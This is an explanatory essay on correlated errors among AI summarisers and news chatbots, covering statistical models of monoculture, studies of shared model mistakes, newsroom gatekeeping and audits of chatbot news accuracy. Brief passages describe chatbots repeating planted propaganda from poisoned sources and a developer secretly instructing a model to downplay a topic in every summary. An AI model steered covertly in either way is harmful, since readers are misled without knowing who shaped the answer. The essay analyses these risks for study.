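Statisticians can express correlation as a number of independent readers. For each document, score a reader 1 for missing the important fact and 0 for catching it. Then r is the correlation between two readers' scores over many documents. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same facts. If every pair among n readers has the same r, then:

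effective number of readers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from averaging. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, while correlated errors cancel less. The effective number is the number of independent readers whose average would be as reliable as that of the n correlated readers.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation (r) of about 0.68 between runs of the same model. Ten readers with that correlation are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent readers. Adding more readers barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 1.47.

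The effective number can understate the risk of total failure. When 10% of misses have a common cause, r is only 0.09 and the ten offices count as 5.5 independent ones. Using 5.5 in the independent calculation gives a chance of about three in a million that all of them miss the exemption, but the actual chance is one in a hundred. An institution that fears total failure should measure how often everyone misses the same fact, because r describes only pairs of offices.

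### Majority votes

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is the classic argument for having many readers. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. Nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right decision by majority vote 90% of the time.

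If nine people vote and all take their view from one summary that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, because their nine votes contain no more information than one.

Under the theorem, however, independent reading helps a committee only if its members read well enough. If the nine members skim the bill and each is right only 55% of the time, their majority is right 62% of the time, so they would do better with the summary. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

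### A more accurate tool that leaves everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) also applies the term to systems that share components, such as training data. Critics often compare monoculture to planting one crop everywhere, which works well until a disease arrives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

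In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

A small example with three applicants, one good and two equally poor, shows how this can go wrong. A firm's own ranking puts the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The algorithm puts the good applicant first 64% of the time, second 24% and last 12%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

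| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.5% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.2% | 44.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 44.0% chance of hiring the good applicant, compared with 44.5% if both had ignored the algorithm.

This happens because firms with separate rankings assess applicants independently. If the firm that hires first overlooks the good applicant, the other firm's ranking still favours that applicant 72.5% of the time. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm moves down the same list.

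Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different applicants at the top, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second. Second, the firm hiring second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though it leaves them worse off. A much more accurate algorithm would still benefit both.

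The conditions don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 applicants, the firm hiring second can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The loss can also be small, about 4% in one example. In another example, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

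*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the damage. However many firms and rankings there are, the best possible set of choices is worth at most twice what firms get by each pursuing their own interest, so up to half the possible value could still be lost. The proof assumes that no applicant has a negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. If a ranking consistently gets some pairs wrong, the limit weakens, and without the assumption there is no limit. This is a serious exception for summaries, because a model that reliably ranks exemptions below deadlines would have that kind of bias.

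Firms competing for an applicant are more like two newspapers looking for different stories in a 300-page inquiry report than like legislators, who don't compete for a clause in the same way. If both papers use the same summary, the slower one gets the summary's second-best story. If its reporter reads the report instead, she may find a better story that the summary left out.

### How often models make the same mistakes

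Offices that use different models are better protected only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they compared how often the models chose the same answer with how often they would have if each had picked a wrong answer at random.

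| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after controlling for company and, where known, underlying design. An institution that buys the two best models from rival companies may therefore get errors that overlap more than those of two mediocre models.

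Models can also be more alike than their product names suggest. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

The researchers then had 20 models rate résumés for a simulated job market. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked its interviewees at random, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). Some of that gap is legitimate, because competent firms would all reject an unqualified applicant. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani (2026) reran hiring algorithms to see how applicants would have fared if they had applied for every position. Applicants would have to apply widely to be sure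 a human considered them.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for some shared failures. It concerns programs that learn from one dataset to sort cases into two classes. Sometimes a program gets a case wrong because of random choices during training, and retraining may help. At other times the dataset contains no example of that kind of case, so every program that learns from it is likely to fail. If a group makes up one case in 1,000, a random dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. With 5,000 cases the chance is 0.7%.

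Something similar probably applies to summaries. Asking for another summary might bring the exemption back if the model left it out because of an unlucky choice of words. But if the model has learned to treat exemptions as minor details, ten more summaries may all omit it.

### Forecasts and prediction markets

Forecasting is a useful test of correlated error because events eventually show who was right. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. At 0.77, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

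The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they had in common was a lack of information. The human range also comes from other research, which used different questions. Still, the models did tend to err in the same direction, overestimating how likely events were.

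Begin and colleagues studied prediction markets, in which traders bet on answers and the price reflects their combined judgement. The traders were ten copies of a small Llama model, choosing between a true and a false answer. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). Markets with five to 40 copies did about equally well.

Models from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for copies of the same model. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Using different families therefore helps, but much less than you would expect from the number of products.

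Some of the correlation comes from preference training, a late step in development that teaches a model to favour the answers that people or other models rate more highly. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. So training that improves an assistant's answers may also make its repeated mistakes more alike.

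The models were mostly small. Their questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which Begin and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the correlations, since the models could have learned the same myths.

### Hard questions and human errors

Models can make the same mistake because a question is hard, just as two students who never met may fail the same exam question. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, accounting for question difficulty. Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan had earlier helped raise the alarm, Garg through the study of correlated errors and Raghavan through the 2021 hiring model.

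They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each model is and how hard each question is. Those estimates predict how often two models should agree if nothing else connects them. Against that baseline, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those also looked uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models. If every model in a sample fails the same question, the method treats the question as hard, when the models may just share a weakness. For Helm, the researchers could not tell which explanation was right. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, models seemed to cluster by who had built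 them, and the researchers concluded that there was some monoculture.

Difficulty matters for people as well. Suppose staff in the ten offices read bills separately and never talk. One clause in five is so hard to find that each reader misses it half the time, and nobody ever misses the others. Each office still misses 10% of clauses on average, but all ten miss a given clause about once in 5,000 cases (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰). The original calculation of once in ten billion was therefore far too low. Their r is 0.44, which makes them equivalent to two independent readers. Even so, all ten would be about 500 times as likely to miss a clause if they shared one summary.

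The ten offices all missed the exemption, either because it was hard to find or because their models share a blind spot. The immediate result is the same, but what they should do next depends on the cause. If the clause is hard for everyone to find, changing models won't help much, and neither will adding a human who reads at the same speed. If the models share a blind spot, even an ordinary reader might catch the exemption.

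People also share mistaken beliefs, which models may learn from them. Spiro compared average errors in five subject areas and found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the resemblance disappeared. Five data points can't establish much, but these results don't suggest that the models were spreading new errors. Spiro also followed 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected if people were gradually learning the truth. That test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are more skilled than most people who consult a chatbot.

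### Do different models leave out the same facts?

The research on exam questions, résumés and forecasts doesn't involve summaries. Picking the wrong answer from four options is a different kind of error from leaving out a clause, so correlations of 0.68 or 0.77 don't necessarily apply to summaries. Studies of which facts models select are more relevant.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a direct measurement. The researchers had 13 models summarise medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words. They broke each source into claims and recorded which ones each summary included. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what would be expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

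Repeated summaries by the same model scored about 0.75 to 0.80. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families, so changing supplier did not reliably change which facts were selected. Larger and newer models also agreed more closely with GPT-4o mini, the reference model. However, all 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. Agreement about what to include is also partly a good sign, since every summary of a drug trial should name the drug.

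*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) is a more recent comparison that includes human readers. The researchers used 120 web documents in which people had highlighted passages for their own purposes, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences in each document by importance. For a typical document of 70 sentences, they compared sets of 14 sentences.

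| Pair | Sentences in common | Expected from position and length | Sentences the second set adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

As the last column shows, another human reader would give an institution almost twice as many new sentences as another company's model would. Much of the overlap between the models is because they tend to pick sentences of similar length in similar places, but they still share 2.8 sentences beyond what this explains, compared with 0.6 for the human readers.

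After adjustment for position and length, the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two human readers, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed 5.1 times as much. The smallest models agreed with each other about as much as people did. Pairs of 2026 models agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024, but the newer group also contained more large commercial models, so age may not be the reason.

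Part of the gap in agreement between models and readers came from how the sentences were selected. Each model supplied its top 14, while the researchers chose 14 at random from everything a reader had highlighted. When they selected the models' sentences the same way, the gap halved. The models also shared an instruction, while the readers had none. Ten legislative aides with the same instruction might agree more than ten people highlighting articles for pleasure. Rewording the instruction changed GPT-5.4's choices only slightly, but asking what a reader would highlight, instead of what was most important, changed them a great deal.

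*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* reports the same pattern in expert work. When asked for the limitations of cancer papers, the models tended to name similar ones, while the experts named different and complementary ones. But each model's list tended to combine points from several experts, so some of the similarity may mean that the models were thorough. An institution that could afford only one reviewer might have learned more from a model than from an expert.

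Other evidence is less direct. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports that commercial and open models covered categories of key facts in fairly similar proportions in English, but less so in Chinese. This is only weak evidence that they include the same individual facts, because two summaries can each include half the numbers in a report without including the same ones. In *FABLES* (2024), an evaluation of book summaries, reviewers criticised every model for leaving out important information. Material at the back of the books, such as dedications and author biographies, also distorted summaries by all the models.

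Different models sometimes omit the same information, but not always. ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot all left the same woman out of their summaries of a Buddhist text. But GPT-5 represented speakers in the middle of European Parliament debates much better than Claude Sonnet 4 did, so a legislature using both would have recovered some of what Claude omitted.

Models seem to choose similar facts, and newer ones may be more alike, but none of these studies measured how often several models all omit the same decisive fact. To find out, researchers could plant one such fact in each of several hundred documents, have five models summarise every document, and count how often all five leave it out. If each model missed 10% of the facts independently, all five would miss the same one only once in 100,000 documents, so even a few joint misses would be strong evidence of correlation. Human readers would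 also need to do the task, so that researchers could distinguish facts that models in particular miss from facts that are hard for anyone to spot.

### Fixing a shared error

Sharing also lets one correction help every office, which the calculations so far have ignored. Suppose each of the ten offices has a 5% chance of checking its summary against the bill and finding the missing exemption. If each office has a separate summary, a check helps only the office that makes it, and an average of 0.95 offices remain misled. If all ten share one page that any of them can correct, there is a 40% chance that somebody fixes the error (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the average falls to 0.60.

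People may check less when they assume that somebody else will. In this example, though, each office's chance of checking could fall from 5% to about 0.5% before the shared page misled as many offices on average as the separate ones. The shared page still has a 6% chance of misleading all ten offices, far higher than if each office read independently.

The benefit also depends on timing. A corrected page helps an office that hasn't acted yet, but if the office has already told 200 small care homes to buy generators, someone needs to call it about the mistake. If the ten readers are newspapers that have already published the error, the correction has to reach their readers too.

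## Gatekeeping: who decides what reaches newsrooms and their readers

A newspaper can repeat or correct a mistake about the generator bill only if it covers the bill. Gatekeeping means selecting which information reaches the people who will act on it. Legislators introduce hundreds of bills a year and a local paper has room for only a few, so most of the selection happens before readers see anything.

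The psychologist Kurt Lewin observed that news travels through channels with gates, where either fixed rules or people decide what gets through. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964; first published in 1950) examined one of these people, whom White called "Mr. Gates". He chose the national and international stories for a morning paper in a Midwestern city. For a week in February 1949, he kept every agency story he rejected and wrote his reasons on each one after finishing his pages at one in the morning.

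Three news agencies sent Mr. Gates about 12,000 column inches that week, and he printed 1,297. Many of his reasons for rejecting stories were practical, such as "No space", which he wrote 168 times. Others were personal, such as "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides". He also admitted to a prejudice against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". One evening all three agencies sent a story in which an American cardinal criticised their reports on the trial of another cardinal. Mr. Gates rejected it three times, twice as propaganda. His paper had three competing suppliers, but he alone chose from what they sent, so his dislike of the story was enough to keep it out.

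White studied only one man for one week, but Walter Gieber later studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin and found them passive, with little critical interest in what the agencies sent. If editors are passive, the people who supply their stories have more say in what readers see.

Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, studied 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio. Each editor chose 21 stories from each of two made-up wire files of 98. One file had the usual mix of subjects, and the other had 14 stories on each of seven subjects. Accidents and disasters made up 7% of the usual mix and 7% of the editors' choices from it. In the equal file they made up 14% of the stories, and their share of the editors' choices rose to 21%. Political stories fell from 22% of choices to 10%.

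The proportions editors chose from the two files were virtually unrelated, whereas editors with firm views about the right mix would have chosen similar proportions from both. International news was an exception to the pattern, because editors used much less of it than the usual file offered. Seven subjects are few data points, but these editors, who averaged 13 years in journalism, seem to have taken much of their sense of proportion from the wire.

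A reporter who picks stories from an AI digest may overlook how much of the selection the tool has already made. Suppose the tool reduces 100 new bills to a list of 20, and she covers ten of them. She may feel that she chose the stories, but the tool had already excluded 80 of the 90 bills she left out.

### Editors, wire services and AI summarisers

| Question | Wire editor | Wire service | AI summariser |
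|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see what it left out? | Colleagues can, readers can't | Only by comparing it with another agency or the event | Yes, if they have the source; rarely, if it searched the web |
| Who answers for mistakes? | The editor and the paper | The agency, which corrects its copy | The publisher, if there is one; otherwise it is often unclear |
| Does it have rivals? | Other papers and broadcasters | Two or three large agencies | A few large developers |
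| Can outsiders influence it? | Yes, one paper at a time | Yes, and many papers at once | Yes, and many products at once |

An AI summary of a single bill is easier to check than Mr. Gates's front page was, because anyone can compare the summary with the bill. An answer based on a web search is harder to check, because the reader may see which pages it cites but not which ones the software passed over.

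The contrast is sharper on who answers for mistakes. A reader who disliked Mr. Gates's front page could telephone the paper. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports a complaint made in July 2026 by Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. He said AI companies are "inserting themselves between newsrooms and audiences" and hiding bylines and editorial principles. The complaint is fair, although the EBU's members compete with these companies for attention. BBC research found that 42% of UK adults would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, so a newsroom can lose readers' trust because of errors it didn't make.

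Newspapers depended on a few suppliers before AI. White noted that most of America's roughly 1,780 daily papers were in smaller cities and relied on a single regional wire.

### Where the selection happens

Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot for this week's most important bills. An exemption on page 47 of one bill has to get through five stages, and different people control them.

| Stage | What it settles | Who controls it |
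|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Which documents the model receives | The search provider, and publishers who block or allow copying |
| Ranking | Which documents or passages come first | The search provider or the tool's designer |
| Default instructions | What the summary should emphasise | The developer, or a newsroom with its own tool |
| Training | What the model tends to treat as important | The developer |
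| Length limit | How much can survive | The tool's designer, the newsroom or the user |

Retrieval failures seem to cause most of chatbots' mistakes about recent news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Three LLMs classified the 1,497 errors and found that in more than 70% of them, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had found a page on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but the English sources that chatbots found said 10% to 12%, so a chatbot could report its source accurately and still answer incorrectly. Accuracy was 79% for Hindi and 89% to 91% for the other languages.

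Publishers do some of this gatekeeping. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and Suzgun and colleagues suspect this is one reason chatbots differ so much in how often they cite it. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. If a newsroom restricts copying, chatbots may stop citing it and instead cite a less careful newsroom that allows it.

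Default instructions are harder for outsiders to examine. Developers give a chatbot a "system prompt", instructions it receives before the user's question. Of the five leading systems in the study, only Grok and Claude had system prompts published in a form the researchers could quote. Other defaults are visible in their effects. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that Google switches off its AI Overviews for some searches about breaking news and shows publishers' own stories instead. This editorial decision by one company affects a very large number of readers.

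A newsroom that builds its own tool can choose the documents, write the instructions and raise the length limit. It could tell the model to list every exemption in a bill. It has the least control over how the model is trained, though it can choose a different model.

That choice is limited. The six chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' study came from four developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. There are fewer suppliers than products, because some companies sell another company's model under their own name. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Newsrooms can also download open models and run them on their own computers. This avoids a supplier's default instructions, but the models keep the tendencies they learned in training.

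Competition makes some difference. Chatbots that searched the web about the same events used noticeably different sources, so a reporter who consults two of them may learn more than from one. However, similar wrong answers to the Hindi questions recurred across all four developers' chatbots, and models from rival companies tend to pick the same sentences as important.

### Who gets news from chatbots

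Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call AI their main source. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Growth was strongest in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a trade publication, reports that use was not rising in the UK or the US.

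Of those who use chatbots for news, 34% ask for summaries and 42% ask follow-up questions. Readers who know enough to ask a useful follow-up question have some control over what they read, which a front page never gave them. Among users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

### What the news audits measured

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the EBU produced with the BBC, is the largest international audit of AI assistants by broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in May and June 2025 and asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible. The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions.

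| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Serious lack of context | 14% |

Gemini, which had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, considerably raised the overall share of answers with a significant issue. Without Gemini, that share falls to about 34%.

The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. In the BBC's share of the answers, the rate of significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The first study used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger.

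The audit tested question answering, in which an assistant has to find and choose sources before it condenses them, so these figures are not error rates for summaries. Copilot, for example, said that a trial of a bird-flu vaccine was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A tool asked to summarise that article for a reporter could have done so faithfully, and the reporter would have seen the date. The audit also had no human-written answers for comparison, and its reviewers were judging how AI companies had treated work by the reviewers' own employers.

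Audits in 2026 tested newer models but differed on which was best. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* evaluates 12,542 answers from four chatbots. The table compares the chatbots' error rates with the share of multiple-choice questions that the same companies' models got wrong in Suzgun and colleagues' test.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers (Suzgun and colleagues) | Answers with a factual error (Forum AI) |
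|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15% | 9% |
| Gemini | 6% | 25% |
| Claude | 10% | 41% |
| Grok | 5% | 43% |

ChatGPT ranks last in one test and first in the other, and Grok does the opposite. Different model versions may explain part of the discrepancy. Forum AI also marked full answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong than a multiple-choice answer does. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

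Forum AI found that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes its more dramatic finding that 90% of these answers failed, a figure that also counts answers that showed political bias or used poor sources. Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with its experts 86% of the time, so the judges' mistakes could outnumber the errors they found in ChatGPT's answers.

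Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, used harder questions. From February 2026, its staff asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing articles that debunked them. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about fake or mislabelled images. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so its error rate can't be compared with those of the other audits.

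Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said its consumer chatbot consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The objection is partly fair, since two of the three Gemini models were from the older 2.5 generation. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the chatbot could probably find the published fact checks.

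Chatbots did better on ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its separate benchmark, Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods on the more sensitive topics. But several models described rules that apply in only one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A care-home manager in Wales could be misled by such an answer in much the same way as the nine legislators, because it leaves out who the rule covers.

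### AI summaries inside newsrooms

Newsrooms use AI summaries to condense their own articles for readers and to learn what is in other people's documents. Mistakes in summaries of their own articles are easier to find, because the article is directly below the summary and its author works in the same newsroom. Bloomberg began putting AI-written bullet points above its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen summaries, the New York Times reported, though Bloomberg said that 99% met its standards. The two figures are consistent if Bloomberg published thousands of summaries in that time.

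A summary can also go wrong after a story leaves the newsroom. In December 2024, Apple's software condensed BBC alerts into a notification that a murder suspect had shot himself, which the BBC had not reported. Apple suspended the feature for news apps the following month.

Using AI to learn about the news carries a different risk. In *AI in journalism*, a running list of mishaps for Press Gazette, Tobitt (2026) reports that the New York Times presented an AI summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Someone at the paper had apparently mistaken the summary for his actual words.

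An altered quotation is easy to mistake for a real one when a chatbot writes in the style of a news story. In the EBU audit, 12% of the answers that contained direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. Perplexity changed a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. A reporter can catch such changes by searching for the exact words in the original speech or article, which takes about a minute.

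Many other cases on Tobitt's list involve invented freelance writers or broken rules rather than bad summaries. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT to edit them, which its policy prohibited. AI also writes all or part of many articles in which nobody has found a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated. The papers rarely told their readers, and AI use was more common at small local outlets. A digest of local news may therefore be an AI summary of an AI-written article about a meeting that no reporter remembers.

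Published corrections are a poor measure of gatekeeping errors. If a local paper's AI digest of new bills omits an exemption in one bill, the reporter may decide that the bill is too dull to cover. The paper then has nothing to correct, and no tracker will list the story it missed.

### Influence over many digests

Anyone who shapes a source that many tools rely on can shape many summaries at once. Euronews (2025) reported in September that six chatbots from different companies had repeated as fact a fabricated story that a Moldovan politician had compared his people to a flock of sheep. Several of the chatbots linked to sites in the pro-Russian Pravda network. In 1949, someone who wanted to place the story in six newspapers would have had to get it past six editors or one news agency.

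Chatbots were still citing such sources in 2026. In July, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) described chatbots citing an outlet under EU sanctions. In September, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) reached a similar finding, reported in Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Forum AI found that 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet.

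A citation doesn't prove that the outlet misled anyone. An answer about Beijing's position on trade might reasonably cite Chinese state media. It is harder to defend Claude's use of the Chinese tabloid Global Times to answer a question about what form of government the United States has.

Chatbots also resist some propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to write 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the six chatbots were more likely than four search engines to challenge the false claims, so someone who gives up chatbots for a search engine may see more propaganda. Earlier, in September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten chatbots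 had repeated false claims in 35% of its own tests, up from 18% a year before. NPR and NewsGuard used different questions in the two studies, so the results don't show how much chatbots improved.

The same mechanism can spread corrections. After Full Fact published its article on a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window, every model that had called the picture real changed its answer. However, two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated picture of Earth as genuine after Full Fact had debunked it, and Grok corrected a false claim about Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

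A source can influence coverage without saying anything false. The generator bill's sponsor might publish an accurate press release about safer care homes that leaves out the exemption. If search tools rank the release above the bill, digests in ten newsrooms may all repeat the sponsor's emphasis. Press officers have always tried to steer reporters this way, but a reporter who receives a release directly knows who sent it and can discount it.

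Whoever controls a model's default instructions has even wider influence. A developer, or an employee acting alone, could tell a model to play down a subject in every summary it writes. Users would struggle to notice, especially if the developer kept the instructions private. A model may also have a consistent slant that nobody intended. In Forum AI's evaluation, nearly a quarter of answers failed a neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. We can't tell from these results whether anyone chose the slants, but they would reach readers either way.

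### Civic institutions and wider access

Hartzog and Silbey would see much of this as evidence for their claim that AI degrades civic institutions, including a free press. They argue that institutions adapt through relationships between the people inside them, who broaden one another's perspectives and share a commitment to civic goals. In a newsroom, a reporter who has read the bill can tell her editor that page 47 changes the story, and he can ask how many homes it affects. If both read only the same digest, they have little to argue about.

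Their conclusion, that AI is likely to destroy these institutions, goes well beyond the evidence on news. Only 1% of people rely mainly on AI for news, so most of the effect they predict has yet to happen. Ozturkcan (2026) argues more narrowly, in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, that AI answers reliably do harm when they hide their sources, draw attention away from the original authors, and leave those authors without a share of the benefit or a way to object. On this view, the harm depends on design and policy, and a summary that prominently credits its sources may avoid much of it.

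The opposing view is that easy access to summaries weakens gatekeepers who often deserved to lose influence. Mr. Gates rejected nine-tenths of the news for reasons his readers never learned, and the editors Gieber studied barely examined what they received. A reader can now ask for a summary of a bill that no local paper covered. In the Reuters Institute survey, 36% of people who use chatbots for news said they did so to summarise complicated stories, and 33% to translate news into their preferred language. Even a flawed summary may be the first usable account of a bill for someone who can't read the legislature's language.

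So far, though, the benefit goes disproportionately to people who already follow the news. About 19% of those who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. Wider access also depends on someone producing the material. A chatbot can summarise a published bill, but a reporter has to talk to a care-home owner to learn that he asked for an exemption in it. If summaries take enough readers away from news sites, fewer reporters will be paid to do such interviews.

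The case for wider access is strongest when people ask their own questions about documents they have chosen. The man whose mother lives in a 25-bed home could give the bill to a chatbot, ask whether it covers her, and learn about the exemption before any newspaper reported it. If he asks only for the week's political news, he relies on someone else's selection, as Mr. Gates's readers did, and so does everyone else who gets the same digest.

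## Source diversity: safeguards and what each one protects

Source diversity is an institution's access to several sources and readers that don't make the same errors. The number of documents is a poor measure of it. If one model condenses ten articles about care homes for a committee's briefing, the briefing relies on one reader for all ten. A model that tends to leave out exemptions can leave them out of every summary.

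The news chatbot of ChatEurope, a European media project, answers only from vetted news articles. Vetting should keep out propaganda and invented stories, but every answer still depends on how one system interprets the articles. In the Washington Post experiment, readers who saw AI answers similarly got more of their information from one tool, even though they covered more topics. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* reports that they spread their attention over the equivalent of 5.6 topics, compared with 4.6 for other readers. They also took in 69% more information on the most widely read topics, and the AI answers supplied most of that increase. The researchers inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, so the results don't show whether the answers were accurate.

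Diversity of viewpoint is also distinct from diversity of readers. A briefing that quotes an owner, a resident and an inspector has three viewpoints but only one reader if a single model condensed all three statements. Two legislative lawyers with identical politics who read a bill separately add no new viewpoint, yet each may catch what the other missed. The two kinds of diversity do overlap, because an opponent of the bill has a reason to look for exemptions.

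The single-point-of-failure argument has four premises: summaries sometimes misstate or omit something important, people act on them without reading the source, the people who could notice a mistake can't correct it, and many readers share the same errors. Each safeguard weakens some of these premises and doesn't affect the others.

### Links from each claim to its source

A link after each sentence can open the bill at the relevant passage. This makes it easier to go to the source, and adding the links takes almost no effort when the summary covers one document. The links only help if they are correct and readers follow them.

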